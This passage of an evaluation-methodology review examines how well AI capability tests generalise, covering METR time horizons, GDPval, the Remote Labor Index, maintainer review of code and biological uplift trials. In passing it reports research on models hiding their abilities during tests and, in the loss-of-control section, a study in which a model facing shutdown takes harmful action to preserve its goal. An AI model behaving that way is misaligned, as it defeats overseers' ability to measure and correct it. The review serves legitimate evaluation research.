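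Such documentation is helpful, but like the lists of threats that Pearl and Bareinboim criticised, it need not include any argument that the results generalise. Another part of the code comes closer to requiring one, because developers must explain to the EU's AI Office their assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems. Developers could state a target population in that explanation.

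The code is more specific about elicitation, which must be at least state of the art and must minimise the risk that a model hides its abilities. Elicitation must also match both the expected context of use, including the tools that people will connect to the model, and the elicitation ability of the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario. The requirement to match misuse actors is the third condition for ruling out, but it covers only the attackers whom the developer has thought of.

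Developers have to decide for themselves how capable those attackers are, because the code doesn't define a typical person who tries to get dangerous help from a model. For theft of a model's weights, it does define a typical outside threat, as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations, which is much less than the several months it assumes for weight theft.

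The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported with these requirements. It records measures such as flexible limits on how much text a model could generate in cyber tests, and results based on five attempts in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The European Commission's code also accounts for the possibility that the search falls short. Developers must include a safety margin for under-elicitation and for capability gains after the assessment when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. One obvious condition to list would be a user finding a much better configuration. The code also calls for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant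 evaluation. These samples come only from test results, so they help the AI Office judge how the model behaved in the test but not how the test relates to deployment.

### How well the evidence on loss of control carries over

In their review of loss-of-control research, Uuk and colleagues grade the external validity of published studies. They define loss of control as a situation where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system's behaviour. They examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Because some studies covered more than one property, there were 25 combinations of study and property to rate. Three authors rated each combination independently and settled differences by majority vote.

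To grade external validity, they asked whether the models, tasks and conditions were too narrow, whether the setting was realistic and whether the elicitation was appropriate. They also considered whether the experimenters' choices could have affected the outcome and whether the model might have recognised that it was being tested. They graded 24 combinations "proceed with caution" and one "insufficient", and gave none the top grade, "reasonable". Several combinations did better on construct validity, which is whether a test measures the property it is meant to measure.

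Many of the studies used artificial crises. In one, a model faced being shut down, and harmful action was the only way to preserve its goal. If the model takes that action, the result shows that the behaviour can occur in that scenario, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use, where a model usually has other options and nobody has given it such a goal. The artificial setting could also have made the behaviour less likely, and the experimenters noted that their results might understate how common it is.

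Uuk and colleagues conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They call autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies of it disagree. RepliBench tested models on many separate tasks and found that they fell short, while the other study used fewer but more integrated scenarios and reported evidence of the ability. Neither study had a model replicate for a sustained period, without human help, against realistic obstacles.

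For the most dangerous properties, high external validity may be impossible to achieve responsibly. A fully realistic test of replication would let a model try to spread across real computers, and no responsible researcher would run it. Uuk and colleagues therefore treat the low grades as a limit on the evidence researchers can obtain, not as a sign that models lack the ability. The same limit applies to weapons research. For these threats, an evaluator has to rely on the argument linking the proxy to the harm, because nobody will test it by experiment.

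The grades also have weaknesses. The reviewers chose the studies purposively, partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results, and the models dated from mid-2025 or earlier. The verdicts also depend on how strict the raters are. Under stricter scoring, six of the eight properties would be speculative, and under more lenient scoring, agency and strategic deception would be "highly plausible". A study can earn a "highly" label if two of its three validity grades are good, even if external validity is not one of them, as happened with a study that found little situational awareness in models. The finding that no study had high external validity is more robust, because it doesn't depend on how the grades are combined.

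### What Evaluation Cards asks for

Readers can judge whether a result carries over only if evaluators report how they got it. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and turned their recommendations into a reporting framework. It covers five stages:

| Stage | Examples of what to report |
|---|---|
| Design | goals, the property tested and its context, how the tasks were developed, validity |
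| Before execution | scoring, human or other baselines, checks for contamination and gaming |
| Execution | logs, settings, changes made during the run |
| Lifecycle | access to the data, maintenance |
| Publication | results, process, information needed for replication |

The framework has no heading for a target population or sampling frame. They fit most naturally under design, where evaluators describe the test's context and how they developed its tasks. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the design entry would have to include the threat model, the routes to harm that the tests cover, and the routes they leave out.

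Reuel and colleagues also built a tool that fills in part of the framework automatically from public sources, and applied it to about 102,000 results from 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing, such as the prompt template or the limit on output length. Without these settings, a reader cannot tell how hard the evaluators tried to elicit the model's abilities, or whether an ordinary user could easily do better.

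Outside checks are also rare. 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

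## Task sets built from lists of real work

Some evaluations start from actual work instead of a threat, so they come closer to having a sampling frame. Their designers take occupations from government statistics, projects from freelancers or bugs from software projects, then drop whatever they cannot test. To know which population the score describes, a reader needs the original list, the reasons for dropping items and the weights on the rest.

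### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people do, so this doesn't mean that o3 could work alone for 110 minutes.

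METR times skilled people on most of the tasks, has each model attempt each task about eight times, and fits a curve:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task and h is the model's horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and equals 0.5 at zero, so the predicted chance of success is 50% when t equals h. The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. Kwa and colleagues found that a model's 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. With a ratio of five, a model with a 50% horizon of 110 minutes would complete 80% of 22-minute tasks and 20% of nine-hour tasks.

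The original suite had 170 tasks. METR took 97 from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks, and 7 from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour research engineering problems. It wrote the other 66, which take seconds, such as guessing which of four files contains a password. The 2026 version has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks.

METR staff wrote or collected these tasks by judgement rather than drawing them from a list of software jobs, and the conditions for inclusion removed a lot of ordinary work. Every task has an automatic score. None involves working with or competing against anyone else, and few punish a single mistake. The environment seldom changes unless the model changes it. The tasks also require little of the unwritten knowledge that an experienced employee has about a project. The suite includes only tasks that at least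 one person had completed.

METR gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a family of one, instead of the 16 times it would if all tasks had equal weight. The weights stop a few large families from dominating the result, but they do not reflect how often people do each kind of work. To use the transport formula from the section on external validity, an evaluator would need the share of each kind of task in real jobs, and results for the kinds that the suite omits. Without these, the results describe only self-contained computer tasks, mostly in software, with answers that a program can check.

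### Messiness and context

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 "messiness" factors to measure how far their tasks were from real work. The factors include whether a task comes from real life, uses up a limited resource, allows irreversible mistakes, involves a novel situation or needs real-time coordination. Each HCAST and RE-Bench task got one point for each factor present. The mean score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

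Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than expected from the task's length. Extending that line to a score of 12 gives a success rate about 70 points lower than for an average task, but the data can't support this extrapolation because no tested task was that messy, which is another case of the overlap problem.

Within the range tested, messiness lowered performance but did not appear to slow improvement. On tasks of under an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points for both the messier and the tidier group between January 2023 and May 2025. The list of messiness factors may exaggerate the effect on performance for other generations of models, because the researchers chose factors they expected to trouble the models of the time.

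METR's human completion times depend on who does the tasks. In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues took a handful of recent issues from one of METR's own code repositories and compared how long they took the repository's maintainers, who already knew the code, and outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. AI models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. An hour on METR's scale may therefore correspond to only 3 to 12 minutes for someone who knows the code, though this ratio is rough because it comes from so few issues.

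### How much the result depends on the choice of tasks

In a March 2026 note, a METR researcher lists the sources of uncertainty in the horizons and judges the task distribution the most important. Resampling the tasks often moves a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, had a horizon of about 12 hours on the full suite but 7 hours 11 minutes without the 15% of tasks that are public. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and the drop came almost entirely from removing a few RE-Bench problems, all of them public, on which the model had strong results.

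The resampling accounts only for chance in which task families and tasks are in the suite. Like the intervals for generalized accuracy on a benchmark, it cannot account for kinds of work that METR never included. When METR applied the same method to other domains, the horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but those for visual computer use (operating a screen by sight) were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a model with a five-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of three to eight minutes on visual tasks. If horizons double every seven months, the gap equals three to four years of progress.

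*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty barely changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

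*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human completion times, which METR bases only on successful attempts. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

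Many readers use the graph to support a bigger claim. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people posting it to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. One of the original paper's main authors had already replied to such readings in a note for METR, nine months after publication. The note accepts most of the objections to the horizons of individual models. It gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimated horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

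The author also concedes that the population behind the suite is "not super well-defined". METR mostly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage within a year or two, which could introduce selection bias. Any task that a program can grade could also be used for training, so an automatic test may well overstate the ability of models trained on similar tasks. The author adds that a horizon of X hours does not mean that people can delegate all tasks shorter than X hours to a model, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

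The reply defends the trend. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even large errors in individual horizons have little effect on the doubling time. ErnestScribbler's later calculations support this for METR's own suite, but they are not evidence that horizons double equally fast on other work. One of the original paper's checks gives some reason to doubt that they do. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from large open-source projects, the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for the 2024 models on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the human time estimates are inaccurate, because the annotators had put some bugs that took METR's contractors more than an hour in the "under 15 minutes" group.

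### Longer tasks, and tasks that need judgement

METR extended its suite in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons doubled about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

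The update also includes tasks without a simple answer key, one of the main things missing from the original suite. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to assess. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models still lag on such tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues find that they are improving on them too.

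OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers research work that staff had delegated to coding agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour range. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only about a quarter of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). With the same agents, OpenAI would get very different average success rates from different mixes of these tasks.

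Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these records with extrapolations from METR's chart. Naam puts the frontier horizon for an 80% success rate at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from models' scores on a general capability index; METR did not measure it. It is about as long as METR's longest measured horizon at the much easier 50% level. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% ones, a measured 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of roughly 4.5 to 7 hours, and the gap with OpenAI's figure shrinks to a factor of 20 to 35. Naam's own comparison of like models gives a factor of 33.

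A gap of that size could still come largely from the differences between the two populations. If OpenAI rates tasks by how long its own researchers would take, the 5-to-18-fold difference between insiders and contractors would account for much of the gap. Real work also includes tasks that nobody could complete, an objection that Naam discusses. If one task in ten were impossible, a model would have to succeed at 89% of the possible tasks to succeed at 80% of all tasks. On the curve described above, this alone would cut its 80% horizon by more than half. The internal figures still describe the right population for a company that wants to delegate its own research, except that they leave out tasks that staff never thought worth delegating.

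### Occupations and freelance projects

OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, has a more explicit sampling frame than METR's suite. Its designers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and chose 44 occupations within them with high total wages and mostly digital work. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. Other professionals in the same field compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

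Government statistics determine which occupations are included, but the recruited professionals chose which tasks to submit for each one. An occupation with a million workers has the same weight as one with a hundred thousand. The model receives the instructions and files all at once, although in many jobs finding out what the client wants is part of the work.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses freelance projects. It contains 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation, and they represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The projects came from 358 verified freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The designers left out fields that need physical work or direct contact with clients. Human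 judges compare each AI result with the one a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

| | METR's suite | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Tasks that researchers wrote or collected | 44 US occupations, with tasks by people who work in them | Past projects from freelancers |
| Main exclusions | Other people, private context, answers a program can't check | Mostly physical occupations, follow-up questions | Physical work, contact with clients |
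| Weighting | Less weight per task in large families | Equal number of tasks per occupation | Every project counts equally |
| Remaining population | Self-contained, mostly software tasks | Single pieces of office and professional work | Complete, self-contained freelance projects |

All three task sets leave out dealing with other people over the course of a job. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to go along with real usefulness. But they think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job.

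In a larger study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) derived more than 6,000 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people in each occupation do, and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. They found that AI had improved broadly and continuously, with little evidence of sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks. They kept only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so the finding covers the part of the catalogue most open to AI. Work with drawings, machines or software interfaces could show a different pattern.

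### Separating the tasks from the grading

The same model can look nearly expert on one evaluation and nearly useless on another. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 equalled or beat professionals on 70.9% of GDPval tasks, but the model completed only 6 of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index (2.5%). Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour time horizon on METR's tasks, completed 10.

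The length of the projects does not explain these low scores. Remote Labor Index projects average about 25 hours of human work, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* finds that models do not succeed less often on projects that take people longer. Models finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, yet fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. A time horizon has no clear meaning for these projects, because the curve used to estimate it assumes that longer tasks are harder. OpenAI had similarly found that pay did not correlate with models' success on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs.

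The grading rules may also differ in strictness, even though both compare the model's work with a professional's. To measure the effect of grading alone, an evaluator has to grade the same work in two ways. The Center for AI Safety did this when it built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index. It set the judge's threshold so that its overall pass rate matched the human one on four earlier systems, then applied it to two newer models:

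| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

Changing the grader therefore multiplied the scores by two to three, although the projects were the same. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but its scores were wrong because checking a deliverable takes much the same skills as producing one. For instance, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, while its 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this.

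The effect of the tasks alone can be much larger. METR's horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter under the same method. GPT-5.2's score on GDPval was 28 times its score on the Remote Labor Index, so if grading accounted for a factor of three, a factor of about nine would remain. This estimate is rough, because GDPval's experts and the Remote Labor Index's judges may not differ by the same factor as a human and an automated judge. Separating the effect of the tasks from that of the grading would require one group of experts to grade both sets of work.

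Newer models have narrowed the gap. In the Center for AI Safety's results from mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 automated 38 of the 240 projects (15.8%), compared with 2.5% for the best system at the benchmark's release less than a year earlier. The sampling error on the newer figure is about 4.6 percentage points either way, so the rise is far too large to be chance.

Some of the improvement came from a change in configuration. The newer models worked in stronger software, with a second AI agent criticising each draft, and Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of the default $50. Rerunning an old model in the new setup would show how much of the improvement comes from the models themselves. The Center for AI Safety chose the setup to resemble how people actually use these agents, and on that basis the new score is a better estimate of performance in deployment than a score from a weaker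 setup would be.

### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

An obvious real-world standard for a software change is whether the project's maintainers would merge it into the official code. SWE-bench Verified and most other coding benchmarks instead run automatic tests, which working but unfinished code can pass.

METR first tried the stricter standard on its own repository. In the experiment with contractors, maintainers also scored the models' code, from 0 for a change that needed fundamental rework to 1 for one they could merge as it was. Three models made about 30 attempts at the easiest issue for the maintainers, adding simple comments to ten files, and no attempt fully succeeded. In a 2025 METR study of 18 tasks from larger open-source projects, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing changes that METR reviewed was ready to merge.

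In March 2026, METR published a larger comparison in which maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed changes by several AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Because maintainers sometimes reject good code, METR also had them review the original human fixes, which the projects had merged, and adjusted for how often they rejected those. The tasks were the same under both grading methods, so the difference comes from the grading alone. On these projects, a 60% pass rate would mean that maintainers would accept about 30% of all the changes without revision.

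The maintainers judged a single submission, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. An agent that could respond to reviews might get many more of its changes accepted. The result is therefore a good estimate for a team that wants to merge AI code without further work, but too pessimistic for one whose developers send it back with corrections. Estimating how much time those developers save takes experiments with developers, which the next section covers.

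FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, is designed to score agents on the question "Would the maintainer actually merge this PR?" (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to the code. Each task gives the agent a real open-source project and one issue to fix. Graders use hidden tests and a rubric written by a maintainer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the rubric covers correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and the project's own conventions.

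Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 49.1%, in the comparison Anthropic published the following month in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Comparing this with a SWE-bench score doesn't show how much stricter grading lowers scores, because the two benchmarks also use different issues. Cognition favours difficult issues, and version 1.1 reported results on a subset of the hardest ones. An agent that produces mergeable fixes for half of such a set might do considerably better on the routine bugs that make up much of a maintainer's week. The rubric could also make the score too high, since a maintainer who writes the criteria in advance may leave out an objection that only occurs to them when they read the code.

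## Whom the participants in uplift studies stand for

The task sets in the previous section mostly test models working without a person. An uplift study tests people. Researchers recruit participants, randomly assign some of them to have access to a model and the rest to a control group, and set everyone the same tasks. The result is a difference:

uplift = mean outcome with access − mean outcome without access

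The control group normally has the internet, which Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes as the most easily accessible alternative to a model.

Random assignment makes the comparison between the two groups fair, but recruitment is rarely random. The participants are the people who saw the advertisement, met the criteria and agreed to take part. Suppose a model raises success by 20 percentage points for people with laboratory training and by 2 points for people without it. In a trial with equal numbers of each, the average uplift is 11 points. In a population where 10% have training, it is 3.8 points.

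*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) asks researchers to justify their choice of target population and report how the sample compares with it. The description should cover people's experience with AI and their expertise in the subject. The guidelines' template for stating a result also includes the effect with its confidence interval, the comparison and the study period.

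### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the research group Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Seventy-seven participants could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, but no protocols and no teaching beyond safety training and a short course on using AI.

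The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

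Other results tended to favour the models. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059), and a larger share of the model group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that success on a typical task was 1.4 times as likely with models, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

"No significant difference" is therefore a poor summary of this trial. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend choosing, before the trial, the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, then testing whether the data exclude it. Active Site's interval excludes their example, a fivefold increase, but not a doubling.

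Active Site advertised at universities around Boston, on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events. It accepted adults who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques and were free for 20 hours a week all summer. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. Of those who joined, 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological sciences. The sample reasonably represents science students near Boston with a free summer. Anyone applying the result to other people has to argue that those people would respond similarly.

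*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, found a much larger effect with models from the same period. In the study, 57 novices did written and programming tasks in biology, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.4 times as high. The paper reports "4.16 times more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

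Their participants were new to biology, but some had experience testing language models. The ten who did the written tasks alternated between working with and without models in a fixed rather than random order. Differences in the people could explain part of the gap between the two studies, but the need for hands-on work probably explains more of it. Both groups in Active Site's laboratory rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any model.

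### Developers' own trials

Trials by AI developers have often been much smaller. For a 2025 trial, Anthropic hired participants through the contracting companies Sepal AI and Mercor and gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025).

To evaluate Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic recruited biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise. They had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol, which graders checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. Six participants had only the internet, ten had the older Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Protocols averaged 6.6 critical failures with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview, and nobody produced a complete protocol. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is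 useful because many people already have that model, and a comparison with the internet alone would overstate what Mythos Preview adds for them.

Amazon ran a far larger trial with the security consultancy Nemesys Insights. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that the organisers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable participants across four types of weapon. For three of the four types, participants had to have taken at least one relevant college course but not completed a degree in the subject. Gupta and colleagues reason that people without such a course could not act on a model's advice, and that people with a degree could manage without it. The trial found material uplift for one type of weapon. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds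 on a retest.

The trial excluded everyone outside its lower and upper eligibility limits, so it could not test the reasoning behind them. In Anthropic's study, biologists wrote significantly better protocols with Mythos Preview than with the internet alone, which is evidence against the reasoning for the upper limit.

Amazon's participants also played an assigned attacker with a life history, a motive and a budget. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a small pilot study, supports defining the actor this way, because uplift has no clear meaning until researchers specify who is acting, why and with what resources. Participants can learn the attacker's goals and budget from a persona, but they cannot acquire the attacker's practical skill or determination from it.

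### When the model does better alone

A model that performs well by itself may not help the people who use it. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises a trial by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios. The three language models did well on their own, but participants who had one of them were no better than the control group at choosing what to do next, and were worse at identifying the relevant conditions. People gave the models incomplete information and had difficulty using their suggestions. In a trial with 50 physicians, a model that was strong alone also did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning.

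Bean and colleagues' participants represent patients only in some respects. They were reading about someone else. A real patient can describe symptoms that no scenario mentions and has more reason to keep asking, but may also be frightened or in pain. The trial also gave models to people who might never have chosen to consult one about their health, so it measured the effect of requiring everyone to use a model. The effect could be better or worse for people who already choose to use one.

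Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that uplift studies add a third group, in which the model works alone. Without this group, researchers can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or the way people used the model. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices often scored lower than the models did alone. In Anthropic's protocol trial, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical failures working alone, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it.

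On a written task, a user can give the model the question and copy its answer, so anyone who trusts the model enough can match its solo score, the score it gets without a human. An uplift study whose participants often overrule a model that is better than they are will understate what such a user could achieve, and more users may work this way as they learn. Patients can't just hand over a question, because they have to describe their symptoms to the model, so in medicine the solo score describes a user who reports everything relevant.

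### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR's developer trials randomise tasks instead of people. Experienced open-source programmers list the tasks they plan to do on their own projects, and each task is then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Because the interval comes so close to zero, the result would count only as suggestive under the May 2026 principles, which set a threshold of p < 0.005 for new causal claims about AI.

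METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports the change in completion time with AI:

| Developers | Estimated change | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

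By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

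These missing tasks have an inclusion probability of zero, and leaving them out can hide much of the time AI saves. Suppose all tasks would take equally long without AI, and AI shortens 60% of them by 5% and the other 40% by half. If developers submit only the first group, the measured time saving is 5%, but the average over all their work is 23%.

Random assignment did not fully protect the comparison within the sample either. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they could not use AI on it, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the slowest tasks, the measured average time without AI is too short and the estimated saving too small. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

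METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than these estimates, and its *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable". A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), raises the overall speedup from 6% to 20% by adjusting for the missing tasks and developers. However, the author chose values that favour a high figure, to see how much selection could matter.

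Researchers who use data from ordinary work don't have to persuade anyone to give up AI. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of a researcher at Anthropic, though some colleagues at METR dispute this. The data include the enthusiastic users that METR's trial was missing. But there is no control group, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how much research the extra code produces and whether code quality has stayed the same.

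### Volunteers in place of attackers

METR could in principle list the contributors to open-source projects and pay a random sample of them enough to take part, but nobody can sample people who are planning a biological attack this way. Trials about weapons use volunteers instead, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that findings from harmless uses do not readily carry over to malicious ones. Attackers have to hide what they are doing, for example, and the concern is what the most determined attackers could achieve, rather than what the average user could.

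The differences can affect the success rate with a model and the uplift in different ways:

- **Skill.** People with more laboratory skill succeed more often with or without a model. The model may add little for someone who would have succeeded anyway, and a great deal for someone who would have narrowly failed. Skill at using models is simpler. Active Site's participants had four hours of training in it, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for analysis. An attacker with more practice would probably get more help, so on this count the trial understates both success and uplift.
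- **Motive.** Volunteers work for pay and can stop without losing much, which probably makes their success rate too low. But they also have a legal laboratory with the materials already in it. Attackers have to obtain these in secret, and a trial that leaves this out makes success look easier than it is.
- **Persistence.** Models give wrong answers, and someone who keeps checking and trying again will recover from more of them. Volunteers who give up early make a model look less useful. In the other direction, Active Site switched off the safety classifiers on its models, so its participants did not need persistence to get past them.
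- **Time.** An attacker may have months or years. More time would raise success in both groups, but could widen or narrow the gap between them. The model group's lead in the intermediate steps might turn into completed tasks, or the internet group might catch up. In cell culture, the model group succeeded about six days sooner, which in a long project might mean only an earlier finish.

The rules of a trial can also exaggerate uplift. Active Site blocked email and messaging and did not let participants post questions on forums, but an attacker with a knowledgeable accomplice may already have some of the help that a model would provide.

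We don't know the size of any of these effects, and they don't all work in the same direction. Reweighting the volunteers can't correct for them without a description of the attackers.

### A chosen group as a bound

Evaluators can reply that the volunteers do not need to be representative. Testing under favourable conditions is meant to rule out a capability, and the same argument applies to people. If capable novices with ample time and an unrestricted model fail, worse-placed attackers should fail too. Anthropic's protocol trial makes most sense as a test of this kind. Its participants were PhD-level biologists, even though it was one of the company's tests for known biological weapons, where the main concern is people with a basic technical background.

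This argument works for the success rate with a model, but not for uplift. Suppose a model raises experts' success rate from 60% to 70% and novices' from 1% to 30%. The experts' 70% is an upper bound on the novices' success rate with the model, but the experts' uplift of 10 points is smaller than the novices' 29. A developer whose safety threshold refers to uplift for novices therefore cannot infer from a small uplift among experts that novices' uplift is also small.

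Participants must also match or exceed the attackers in every respect that matters, because an advantage in one may not make up for a disadvantage in another. Anthropic's biologists had plenty of knowledge but only 16 hours. Active Site's novices had up to 156 hours and a working laboratory, but little practice with models, and the models have since improved. Hong and colleagues therefore advise against treating their results as an estimate of worst-case risk.

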